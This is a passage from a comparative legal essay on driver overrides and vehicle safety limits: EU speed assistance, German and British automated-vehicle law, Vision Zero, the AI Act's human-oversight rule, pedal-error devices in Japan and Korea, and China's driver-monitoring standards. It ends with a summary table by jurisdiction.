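It also does nothing about drunk drivers whom the police haven't caught. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026) attributes about a quarter of road deaths to alcohol and says about 2% of drivers in random breath tests are over the limit. At that rate, most drivers stopped by a sensor with 99.9% accuracy would be over the limit. However, most European countries have a lower alcohol limit than most American states, and police may test more often at times when people drink, so the share of all trips with a drunk driver is probably well below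 2%.

Drivers cannot switch off the event data recorder, which stores the car's speed, its braking and the state of its safety systems around the time of a crash. The data must be anonymous, and national authorities may use them only for accident research and analysis. The recorder could therefore help researchers learn how often drivers had overridden a safety system before a crash, but it cannot be used to hold a particular driver accountable. A timed override that drivers had to justify afterwards would need a different rule on data.

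The European Commission's *Neue Vorschriften zur Verbesserung der Straßenverkehrssicherheit* (2022) ("New rules to improve road safety") predicts that the regulation will save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. That is about 1,600 a year, or 8% of current road deaths. The evaluation due in 2027 should show whether the forecast was realistic. It will have some evidence on overrides, because the Commission requires manufacturers to report how often drivers switch off or override ISA.

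The EU may relax its oldest hard limit, the 90 km/h speed limiter on lorries and large vans. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting electric vans weighing between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes, according to *Exemption for N2 electric vehicles from speed-limiter requirements*, from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups. Many of these vans exceed 3.5 tonnes only because of their batteries, and a diesel van that does the same work doesn't need a limiter.

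The European Commission argues that the exemption is consistent with its road safety policy because modern vans have intelligent speed assistance (ISA) and other assistance systems. ETSC (2026) objects to the exemption. The Commission's comparison with diesel vans is fair, but its argument about ISA is weaker because drivers can switch ISA off, unlike a governor. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2025/0424/COD COM (2025) 999* listed the proposal as still under discussion in August 2026.

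### The reports of July 2026

In July 2026, several newspapers and websites reported that the European Commission wanted to use satellites to hold cars to the speed limit, perhaps from 2030. Much of the coverage originated with the *Daily Mail*. *The EU (Still) Wants to Control Your Speed Via Satellite* (Hurd, 2026) repeats the newspaper's quotation from an unnamed source, who called today's ISA "just an interim stage". According to IamExpat's *Could the EU automatically slow down your car by 2030?*, the Dutch newspaper AD reported a milder version in which drivers could still exceed the limit temporarily in an emergency. That would resemble New York's limiter with its 15-second button.

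Hurd cites no official document, and newmobility.news reports that the European Commission has not proposed a speed control that drivers can't disable. The nearest official text is the Commission's February 2026 report on its road safety policy. On vehicle safety, the Commission promises to introduce advanced safety systems faster, support the move to connected and automated vehicles, and evaluate the General Safety Regulation in 2027. It separately promises governments guidance on managing speed. None of these commitments is to a speed control of that kind.

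The evaluation could lead to such a proposal, but the Commission could not impose it alone. The driver's freedom to exceed the prompted speed is part of the regulation itself, so the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to remove it.

British newspapers published similar stories in 2013. The Truth About Cars' *EU Pushes Back Against British Government & Media* (2013) quotes the Commission's reply that there was no proposal and none on the way. Six years later the EU made ISA compulsory but let drivers override it, an outcome that neither the newspapers nor the Commission had predicted.

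Tesla's supervised driving system raises the opposite problem, because it can speed on the driver's behalf. In September 2026, ETSC asked the Commission and EU governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. One, an offset, lets the car travel at a set margin above the speed limit, which ETSC says breaks UN and EU rules. Whether or not regulators agree, the case for letting people exceed the limit doesn't extend to this function, because a driver who overrides ISA has usually seen a reason to do so at that moment, whereas an offset makes speeding the car's normal behaviour and the driver may set it once and forget it.

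### A driver in control at all times

The idea that a driver must be able to overrule the car has an older source in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined. The convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must "at all times be able to control" their vehicles or guide their animals. Another article requires drivers to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can carry out any manoeuvre the situation demands.

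The treaty was meant to address inattentive or incompetent drivers, not computers. When cars began to brake by themselves, lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty allowed this. On a strict reading, a driver isn't in control while the car is braking against their wishes, but on a looser reading, it is enough that the driver can cancel the braking.

Under an amendment that took effect in March 2016, the treaty allows any system that affects how a vehicle is driven if the system complies with UN technical regulations or the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore does not give drivers a general right to an override. A lorry's speed governor, for example, is lawful although the driver can't override it, because a UN regulation covers such devices. If the UN adopted standards for a limiter that enforced local speed limits and couldn't be overridden, the treaty would allow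 it, but the EU's own regulation would not.

Under the 2016 amendment, a vehicle still needed a driver. A second amendment, in force since July 2022, treats this requirement as met while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with a country's technical rules and its law on how such vehicles may operate. This applies only in that country, so a driverless shuttle that is legal in Hamburg has no automatic right to drive in Vienna.

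The treaty once required human control but now lets each country decide how much to require. Germany and Britain have used that freedom differently.

### Germany's drivers and technical supervisors

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow cars that drive themselves for part of a journey while a person remains ready to take over. The driver must be able to override or deactivate the system at any time. While the system is driving, the driver may turn their attention away from the road, but must resume control without delay when it signals them to. They must also do so when it should be obvious that the system can no longer drive safely, for instance because a tyre has burst.

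The person who switches the system on remains the driver in law, but meets their duty of care by using the system as intended and responding properly to its requests. The vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, is liable to victims even without fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't first have to prove whether the person or the software made the mistake. The 2017 law doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries caused by an automated system to €10 million.

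The duty to notice obvious problems without being asked is the difficult part. People who are allowed to read their email will miss things an attentive driver would see, and a court will judge afterwards what was obvious. The law also requires the system to give enough warning before a handover but does not specify how many seconds. Some drivers in the experiments needed more than half a minute to steady their steering.

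A second law, in 2021, allowed vehicles with no driver in areas the authorities have approved. It replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person who may be in a control room and need not watch the vehicle constantly. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. The vehicle may not break the rule on its own initiative. It stops safely, proposes to drive around the van, and waits for the supervisor's decision. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle must check whether the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. If it would, the vehicle must refuse and remain in a safe state. Otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre itself. The vehicle must also stop safely if it loses its radio connection to the supervisor.

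This unusual arrangement lets a person decide whether the vehicle may depart from a traffic rule, but lets the machine override that person for safety. It is sensible because each has information the other lacks. The supervisor can judge whether the van is likely to move, while the vehicle's sensors can detect a cyclist approaching from behind. The arrangement would also be a reasonable way to handle the cyclist and the double line in Suryana and colleagues' interviews, although a supervisor responsible for many vehicles might keep the passenger waiting. San Francisco's power cut showed the problem of too many vehicles requesting help at once.

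### The ethics commission on compulsory automation

Before the first of these laws took effect, the German government asked a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to work out ethical rules for automated driving. Udo di Fabio chaired the commission, which published 20 rules in June 2017. They are not binding, but the 2021 law adopted one almost directly. Under that rule, a vehicle that can't avoid endangering somebody's life may not choose between people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

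In its sixth rule, the commission says that introducing automated systems, especially ones that prevent collisions, may be ethically required if they can reduce harm. But it calls a legal duty to *use* fully automated transport questionable "if it entails submission to technological imperatives", because the law would then reduce a person to a mere element in a network. It objects to making automation inescapable in practice for the same reason.

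The law can make safety equipment compulsory and still leave the person driving. Emergency braking takes over for a second and then returns control, whereas a ban on human driving would remove the driver's role altogether. The commission also puts safety first. It would allow automated vehicles only if they cause less harm than human drivers, and it wants the law to balance personal freedom against the freedom and safety of others.

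The rule's objection is conditional, so it is less of an obstacle to a ban on human driving than it first appears. A passenger who owns a driverless car, sets the route and can stop when they like is hardly a mere element in a network, but someone whose every trip depends on a central traffic computer comes much closer to being one. The commission doesn't say where the line is, or how many deaths a country should accept to avoid crossing it. Its point about inescapability is more original. If insurers charged human drivers more than they could afford, people who love driving would be no freer than if parliament had banned it.

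### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in. A car that its driver has to supervise doesn't qualify, no matter how much of the steering it does. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it drives itself, which addresses the problem with names like "Autopilot".

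A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system is on. If the car runs a red light or hits a cyclist, the user-in-charge is not guilty of a driving offence. Regulators can instead fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

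Even when the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge must have a licence, be sober enough to drive, keep the car insured and roadworthy, and make sure that children wear seat belts. They must also take over when the car issues a "transition demand". Their immunity lasts until the end of the transition period, whether or not they have responded. This is close to the rule suggested earlier for supervisors, under which the company stays responsible until a person has had a realistic chance to act. Its fairness will depend on the length of the period, which the Act leaves to the authorisation of each vehicle.

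The Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle on trips with nobody in charge, such as a ride in a driverless taxi. Passengers on these trips are not responsible for the driving.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. When an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, including the person in the driving seat, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If owners knowingly failed to install safety-critical software updates, the insurer may refuse to cover their own injuries or claim back from them what it paid to others.

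The safety standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in most of Waymo's comparisons. Ministers must turn this phrase into a statement of safety principles that regulators can apply.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow companies to run small taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and implement the whole system in the second half of 2027. Until a car has been authorised, the person behind its wheel remains the driver and gets no immunity.

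Several American states have begun ordering speed limiters for dangerous speeders, but the British minister Lord Hendy told Parliament in April that the government had no current plans to introduce intelligent speed assistance for people convicted of speeding (Department for Transport, *Speed Limits*, 2026).

### Vision Zero

British law makes a company answer for a crash after it happens, but Sweden had earlier addressed who is responsible for preventing crashes. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The policy gives ultimate responsibility for safety to those who design and run the road system, such as road authorities, carmakers and transport companies. Road users must follow the rules, but if they don't, because they lack the knowledge, ability or willingness, the designers must take further steps to prevent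 deaths.

If a tired driver drifts across the centre line and hits an oncoming car, a court will blame the driver, but Sweden's Vision Zero policy also requires the road authority to ask why nothing separated the two cars. In response, Sweden has rebuilt many rural roads with three lanes and a barrier, so that each direction gets an overtaking lane in turn. Drivers can't override the barrier, which stops them from crossing into oncoming traffic to overtake.

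The policy bases speed limits on what the human body can survive, which means about 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians. A 2009 analysis of German crashes by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander found that more than 90% of pedestrians survived being hit at 50 km/h. But the risk of death was still over five times as high as at 30, which is reason enough for the lower limit. The European Commission cites World Health Organization figures that exaggerate the difference, with 90% surviving at 30 km/h but only 20% at 50.

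The philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist distinguishes responsibility for what has gone wrong from responsibility for putting it right. A drunk driver can be fully to blame for a death even though the carmaker also has a duty to make such deaths less likely. A designer's duty of this kind has little force by itself, because the Vision Zero road safety policy did not create a new legal liability, and a road authority that leaves a dangerous bend as it is rarely faces a penalty.

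Critics call Vision Zero paternalistic. People accept some risk for the sake of speed, pleasure or convenience, and a state that aims at zero deaths seems to deny them that choice. The usual defence is that road safety measures protect other people, which justifies much of the policy but not all of it. Many drivers and motorcyclists die in crashes that involve no other vehicle, and under Vision Zero the death of a rider who misjudges a bend alone counts the same as the death of a child on a crossing.

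This objection doesn't apply to much of what Sweden has done, because barriers and softer roadsides take almost nothing away from anyone. It is harder to answer for motorcycling. Riders run a far higher risk than people in cars, no known design makes riding as safe, and a strict reading of the goal would seem to require a ban. Sweden hasn't introduced one, and in practice it balances safety against other things people value, although the word "zero" suggests otherwise. The goal gives designers a direction, but some other principle must determine how much freedom they may take away to reach it.

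Sweden had 20 road deaths per million people in 2024, the lowest rate in the EU, where the average was 45. This is only modest evidence for Vision Zero, since Swedish roads were already among the safest in the world before the policy began in 1997, and the country badly missed its first target, of halving deaths by 2007. The EU has since adopted Vision Zero as its aim for 2050, with an interim target of halving deaths between 2019 and 2030. By 2024 they had fallen by 12%. FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026) reports about 19,400 deaths in 2025, a further drop of 3%, but the Commission calculates that the interim target required a drop of 4.6% a year.

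### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and guard against the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar control.

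The General Safety Regulation and Article 14 both require an override. Under the Regulation, the driver can override ISA and emergency braking and is also the person they restrict, whereas Article 14 gives the override to whoever the organisation using the system has put in charge of it. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, a bank employee must be able to reverse the decision, but the applicant gets no override. Germany's technical supervisor can similarly stop a vehicle carrying someone else.

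Article 14 also requires more of the overseer than the vehicle rules require of a driver. The car regulation lets drivers override automatic braking by pressing a pedal, whether or not they understand why the car is braking. That is reasonable when a driver has only a second to act. A loan officer has time to read the file, so the law can expect an informed decision.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

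The AI Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval rules, so Article 14 never applies to them directly. Instead, the Act amends those rules, and nlfnorm.cz's *EU regulations for the automotive industry* lists it among the changes to the General Safety Regulation. Since August 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles. It could do so by requiring a remote supervisor or a stop button for passengers, but the Act doesn't require either.

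The AI Act directly covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. From December 2027, a city that controls its traffic lights with such a system will need someone who can overrule it. The vehicle rules will still apply to cars.

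## Law in East Asia and the role of legal culture

In Europe, a driver can cancel automatic braking by flooring the accelerator, on the assumption that the driver is doing so deliberately. Japan and South Korea are introducing a device for drivers who floor the accelerator by mistake.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

The typical pedal-error accident happens in a car park. The driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, then presses harder because the car isn't slowing down. Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to make this mistake, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. A longer version of the story, Global Issues' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* (2024), adds that seven out of eight such accidents in Britain involve cars with automatic transmission.

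According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed a common rule to a UN working party in September 2022, citing crashes among drivers aged 75 and over. The rule became UN Regulation No. 175, which came into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to the United Nations. Those parties must recognise approvals granted under the regulation but need not make the device compulsory.

The device infers the driver's intention from the surroundings. When the car is stationary, sensors look for an obstacle within 1 to 1.5 metres in front or behind. If the driver then presses the accelerator hard, the device holds back the power and the driver gets a message to release the pedal. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Please Take Your Foot Off the Accelerator" Warning*, the car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at less than 8 km/h.

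This is a safe inference, since almost no driver wants to accelerate hard into a wall a metre away. One rare exception is a driver trying to ram a gate to escape an attacker.

Japan Today's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* reports that Japan will require a device that limits acceleration when the driver presses the wrong pedal. The rule applies to new domestic cars with automatic transmission from September 2028 and to imported ones a year later. In January 2026, the transport ministry extended the rule in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026) ("We are strengthening the standard for pedal-error acceleration control"). The device will also have to detect pedestrians, work while the car is creeping forward with the brake released, and be fitted to lorries of up to 3.5 tonnes with automatic transmission. The additions apply to new types of vehicle from September 2030 and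 to existing models from September 2032.

South Korea's transport ministry proposed a similar requirement in October 2025. It would apply to passenger cars from January 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*. When the ministry announced a separate standard for older cars in August 2026, it still expected the new-car requirement to begin in 2029.

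The standard for older cars defines a mistake differently. According to Financial News' *Certification Standards for Pedal Misapplication Prevention Devices Take Effect on August 27* (2026), pressing the accelerator counts as a mistake if the pedal reaches at least 90% of its travel within 0.25 seconds. If the car is stationary or moving at no more than 30 km/h, the device must cut its speed by at least 30% and warn the driver.

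This definition depends on how the driver presses the accelerator, so it can cover a mistake on an open road. It can also cover a driver who stamps on the pedal deliberately, for instance on a level crossing. A driver who presses more gradually should get full power, which makes this a soft limit, but someone frightened by an approaching train may not think to do that. A lower speed threshold would reduce the problem. The devices that Busan Metropolitan City is providing for 200 taxis with older drivers act only at 15 km/h or less.

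The original UN rule does not cover most of the crashes that made pedal errors notorious. In 2019, an 87-year-old man in Tokyo pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, drove through a crossing at high speed and killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter. In July 2024, a 68-year-old driver left a hotel car park in Seoul, sped the wrong way down a street and killed nine people. Both cars were already moving, and neither had a wall a metre ahead. The rule should prevent many crashes into shopfronts, but it would probably not have prevented either of these.

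Neither country limits the requirement to older drivers. That seems right, because younger people also press the wrong pedal and the device takes away almost none of their freedom. Japan also lets people give up their licence in return for benefits such as cheaper taxis. Since 2022, drivers there have been able to choose a licence that covers only cars with certain safety equipment, which resembles a sober driver's decision to install an alcohol interlock.

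### Driverless services in Japan

Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023, when a revised Road Traffic Act came into force. A company needs the transport ministry's approval for the vehicle and a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The permit application must set out the route, the hours and the people who will supervise the service. The commission consults the local mayor and considers whether the service would benefit residents.

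The operator must appoint a supervisor, who watches the vehicles from a control room or rides in one. The supervisor doesn't have to be ready to drive, but must stop the service if the monitoring equipment fails. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. The police can give the operator instructions, and the commission can suspend or cancel the permit.

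The first permit went to a service in the town of Eiheiji, where small electric carts follow a former railway line. In October 2023, one of the carts touched an unattended bicycle at low speed. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for about five months while engineers improved the carts' ability to recognize bicycles. A small town can manage without a few carts for that long, but the same caution would be much more disruptive in a city whose residents had given up their own cars.

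### When the driver stops paying attention

About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 can steer and control their speed at the same time while the driver supervises, according to *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026). In March 2025, a Xiaomi car using such a system approached roadworks on a motorway at 116 km/h. The driver took control seconds before the car hit a barrier, and three people died.

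China has since approved a mandatory standard for these systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The most detailed account of the standard is the industry ministry's 2025 consultation draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* ("Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system"). The figures below are from that draft and may differ from those in the final standard.

Above 10 km/h, the car must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away from the road, the sequence is:

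1. Within five seconds, the car shows a warning and adds a sound or vibration.
2. Within another three seconds, the warning becomes stronger.
3. Within another five seconds, the car tells the driver to take control immediately.
4. Within another ten seconds, a car with the more advanced kind of system starts to stop by itself.

A driver could therefore look away for up to 23 seconds before the car began to stop. At 120 km/h, it would travel more than 750 metres in that time. The car then turns on its hazard lights and looks for a suitable place to stop, changing lanes if that is safer. Simpler systems, which only keep to a lane or change lanes when the driver asks, must give the warnings but need not stop the car.

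One automatic stop, or three of the stronger warnings within half an hour, also disables the assistance for at least 30 minutes. A driver who has misused the assistance can still drive without it, which makes the penalty much milder than a lockout. The draft applies the ban within a single ignition cycle, so a driver might be able to end it early by parking and restarting the car.

Under the draft, the driver keeps final control over the car's movements. The system must yield whenever the driver brakes harder or accelerates more than it does, and overriding its steering may not take more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift a five-kilogram bag. But the driver can't switch off the monitoring while using the assistance. The draft also forbids a default margin above the speed limit, a function in Tesla's system that ETSC wants European regulators to reject.

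Before using driver assistance, drivers must complete training and confirm that they have understood the instructions. Each time the car starts, it checks the driver's identity by biometric recognition or an account login. This addresses the problem of drivers who borrow or rent a car and don't know its limits. However, a login proves only that someone once completed the training, and it creates a record of who was driving.

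The driver-monitoring tests are narrow because the people in them wear no glasses, hats or masks. Manufacturers must separately document that the system works for people with different features and clothing, but a driver whose glasses interfere with the camera could still lose the assistance.

Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reports that the April 2026 version kept the temporary ban and kept drivers responsible for driving. Japan is moving more slowly on driver monitoring. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require In-Car Systems That Detect Distracted, Drowsy Drivers* (2026) describes a plan to require monitoring systems in new models from 2031 and existing models from 2033, with alarms and steering wheel vibrations to alert drivers.

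For self-driving cars, China issued a further mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on the website NewlyPossible, notes that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law contains nine articles on these vehicles but was still unfinished in November 2026. In a September opinion, the Supreme People's Court told judges to apply the existing law on compensation in the meantime. Victims can claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash, and a court can order companies to hand over the vehicle's data.

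Chinese cities add their own rules. In Shanghai, a company testing driverless vehicles must normally have one remote safety officer for each vehicle, but with permission it can have one for every three. It must also send staff to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes.

### A slower start by default

Many electric cars can reach 100 km/h in under four seconds. In November 2025, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed that every passenger car should start in a mode that takes at least five seconds to do so. Caixin Global's *Beijing Targets EV Performance Hype With Proposed Safety Rules* (2025) attributes the proposal to concern about crashes caused by very fast acceleration. Ge, in *China drafts EV rule to curb acceleration race, shift focus to safety*, adds that the authorities wanted to cool the competition between carmakers.

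The limit would return each time the driver turned the car on, but the driver could choose a faster mode. This makes it a soft limit, much like intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in Europe, which drivers can switch off. It would protect people who borrow a powerful car or press the accelerator harder than they meant to. It would do little about drivers who enjoy fast acceleration, because they would change the mode.

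The ministry's proposal was part of a revision of the general vehicle safety standard. The authorities approved the revised standard, GB 7258-2026, on 31 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Jiemian News' *涉及新能源、智能驾驶等运行安全，新版强制性国标发布* (2026) ("New mandatory national standard covers operating safety of new-energy and intelligent vehicles"), the standard regulates how electric and other new-energy vehicles accelerate from rest. The article gives no figure, so the five-second figure should be attributed only to the draft. The standard also requires pedal-error control in new-energy passenger vehicles.

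A separate Chinese rule restricts "one-pedal" driving, in which the car slows sharply when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so the driver rarely needs the brake. Duan (2026), in *明年7月实施！《机动车运行安全技术条件》强制性国标发布* ("Mandatory vehicle safety standard takes effect next July"), explains that since January 2026 new models may not come to a complete stop this way by default. Critics of one-pedal driving fear that drivers lose the habit of reaching for the brake in an emergency. Tesla had earlier recalled about 1.1 million cars in China, partly because drivers could not choose how strongly the car slowed.

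### Liberty, dignity and order

One possible explanation for these differences is legal culture, the habits of thought about liberty, risk and the state that are said to shape a country's law. On this account, Americans understand liberty mainly as freedom from the state, Europeans care more about dignity and accept precautions against a danger before anyone has proved its size, and East Asian countries give more weight to collective order. The legal scholar James Whitman drew a similar contrast between American liberty and European dignity in a 2004 article on privacy.

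The strongest version of the argument from legal culture is that lawmakers can pass a rule that offends the local idea of freedom, but such a rule is unlikely to last. This can be true even if people in a region don't all think alike. It fits the American seat belt interlock, which Congress abolished within fourteen months. It also fits the German ethics commission's objection to making a person a mere element in a network, and the readiness of China's police ministry to decide how every new car should accelerate.

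Some psychological evidence also supports this. In 2011, Michele Gelfand and colleagues published a survey of 6,823 people in 33 countries about how many social norms their country had and how strongly people disapproved of those who broke them. South Korea scored 10.0 for the strictness of its norms, Japan 8.6 and China 7.9, compared with 5.1 for the United States.

Legal culture doesn't fit the record well as the main explanation for hard limits on ordinary drivers. If it were, these limits should be most common in East Asia and rarest in the United States, but the most restrictive measure ordered for ordinary drivers in any of these regions is the American one against drunk driving, which could keep a car from starting. China's draft acceleration limit no longer applies when the driver selects another mode, and its assistance standard lets the driver override the car at any moment.

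The American mandate has produced no rule and may never produce one, as a defender of the theory could fairly point out. But the full House has twice refused to block the mandate, and the technology accounts for part of the delay. The theory also predicts very little if the mandate's adoption and its failure would both count as confirmation.

Differences within each region are also large. Gelfand's survey gave Portugal 7.8, almost the same as China, and the Netherlands 3.3, yet both countries apply the same EU rules on ISA. Germany, unlike its neighbours, has no general speed limit on its motorways. In North America, Ontario's courts upheld a hard limit on lorries, while the US government abandoned its own proposal. Japan has required a 90 km/h limiter on heavy lorries since 2003, the same speed as in Europe.

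Attitudes to automation also differ within East Asia. In 2014, Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak asked people in six countries about self-driving vehicles. About 87% of 610 respondents in China had a positive opinion, but only 43% of 585 in Japan did. The United States (56% of 501) and Britain (52% of 527) fell in between. These were online samples, and people who like the idea of a self-driving car may not accept their own car refusing a command. Researchers have rarely asked drivers in all three regions about being overridden, so there is little direct evidence that East Asian drivers mind it less than Americans do.

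Legal culture also changes slowly, while regulation can change quickly. The political scientist David Vogel argues that the United States was often stricter than Europe about risks to health, safety and the environment until about 1990, after which Europe became stricter. The two are unlikely to have exchanged deep ideas about liberty and precaution within a few years.

Scholars have already had a similar debate about Japan. Takeyoshi Kawashima argued in 1963 that Japanese people avoided lawsuits because they valued harmony. John Haley replied in 1978 that the country had too few judges and its courts were slow. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato later studied compensation for traffic deaths and concluded that families settled largely because they could predict what a court would award. The apparent cultural dislike of conflict was at least partly a sensible response to institutions.

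### Crashes, carmakers and treaties

Differences in crashes explain much of why the United States and Japan chose different safety devices. Alcohol plays a part in about 30% of American road deaths but only about 5% of fatal crashes in Japan, so, unsurprisingly, Congress ordered alcohol detection while Japan worked on pedal errors. Japan's earlier mandate for automatic emergency braking also followed a rise in accidents among older motorists, according to Autofile's *Japan to make automatic-emergency braking mandatory* (2019).

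The European Union has no pedal-error mandate, although Italy and Germany also have many older drivers, so ageing can't be the only factor. Transmissions probably matter too. Nearly all new cars in Japan are automatic, whereas Europeans have long driven manual cars, in which pedal errors are less common. As more Europeans buy electric cars, which have no clutch, their governments may face the same problem.

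Carmakers' interests help explain the timing. By 2022, about 90% of new cars in Japan already had pedal-error control, so making it compulsory cost the industry little, according to VOI's *Japan To Require Vehicle Gas Pedal Safety Devices Starting In 2028*. In China, BYD, Xiaomi, Tesla, Toyota and Volkswagen were among the companies that helped draft the driver assistance standard. Their involvement may have made the rules more practical, but it also gave them a chance to avoid requirements their cars could not easily meet.

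Liability law gives carmakers in different countries different reasons to have a car intervene or hold back. An American carmaker may face a jury and a large award if its car brakes needlessly, so caution about automatic braking is understandable. In Japan, South Korea and Germany, the party that keeps or runs the car must usually compensate injured people, often without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance pays. This may reduce the legal risk for carmakers, though they can still be liable for defects. German and Japanese law also give similar roles to supervisors of driverless vehicles, which is consistent with the two countries' similar liability systems.

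Shared UN rules best explain the similarities. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States and China do not belong to it, yet China's draft uses the same kinds of warnings as UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition of the UN regulation on driver assistance. China's rules on inattentive drivers are evidently not based on a distinct idea of collective order.

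Trade agreements also limit what a government can require. South Korea's free trade agreement with the United States commits it to accepting American safety standards for cars, and the United States doesn't apply the UN pedal-error rule. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Green Light Duration Extended for Elderly Pedestrians*, a Korean mandate would therefore probably need further consultation. If American imports were exempt, some Korean drivers would lack the device because of the trade agreement rather than anyone's view of freedom.

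These explanations leave some room for culture. Crash statistics don't explain why the EU limits what drowsiness systems may do with data, or why China's system requires drivers to log in and confirm their training. Ideas about privacy and authority plausibly influenced both choices. But culture seems to affect the conditions attached to a device more than the decision to require it, and the table shows few consistent regional differences in who can override whom.

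| Jurisdiction | Device or service | Soft or hard limit | Who can switch it off | Who is liable for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Impairment detection for new cars; no rule yet | Undecided; could be a lockout | Undecided | Usually the driver at fault; manufacturer for defects |
| Virginia | Speed limiter for some convicted drivers | Hard or nearly hard | Nobody in the car | Usually the driver at fault |
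| Ontario | Lorry limiter at 105 km/h | Hard | Nobody in the cab | Driver at fault and usually the lorry's owner |
| European Union | ISA | Warning or soft limit | Driver, until the next start | National law decides; often the driver or keeper, through insurance |
| Germany | Driverless vehicle | No driver to limit | Technical supervisor | Keeper, even without fault |
| Britain | Self-driving car, once authorised | No limit on a driver; the system drives | User-in-charge, by taking over | Insurer first, which can then claim from the manufacturer |
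| Japan | Pedal-error control, from 2028 | Soft if the car has an off switch, otherwise hard | Driver, in models with a switch | Party running the car, unless it can disprove fault and defects |
| Japan | Driverless service | No driver to limit | Operator | Usually the operator; manufacturer for defects |
| South Korea | Pedal-error control for older cars | Soft; a slower press gets past it | Owner, by having it removed | Party running the car, with few exceptions for injuries |
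| China | Driver assistance, from 2027 | Soft for driving; hard for the temporary ban on assistance | Driver can end the assistance but can't disable monitoring while using it | Driver at fault, through insurance first; manufacturer or seller for defects |
| China | Slower acceleration at each start (2025 draft) | Soft | Driver, until the next start | Driver at fault, through insurance first; manufacturer or seller for defects |
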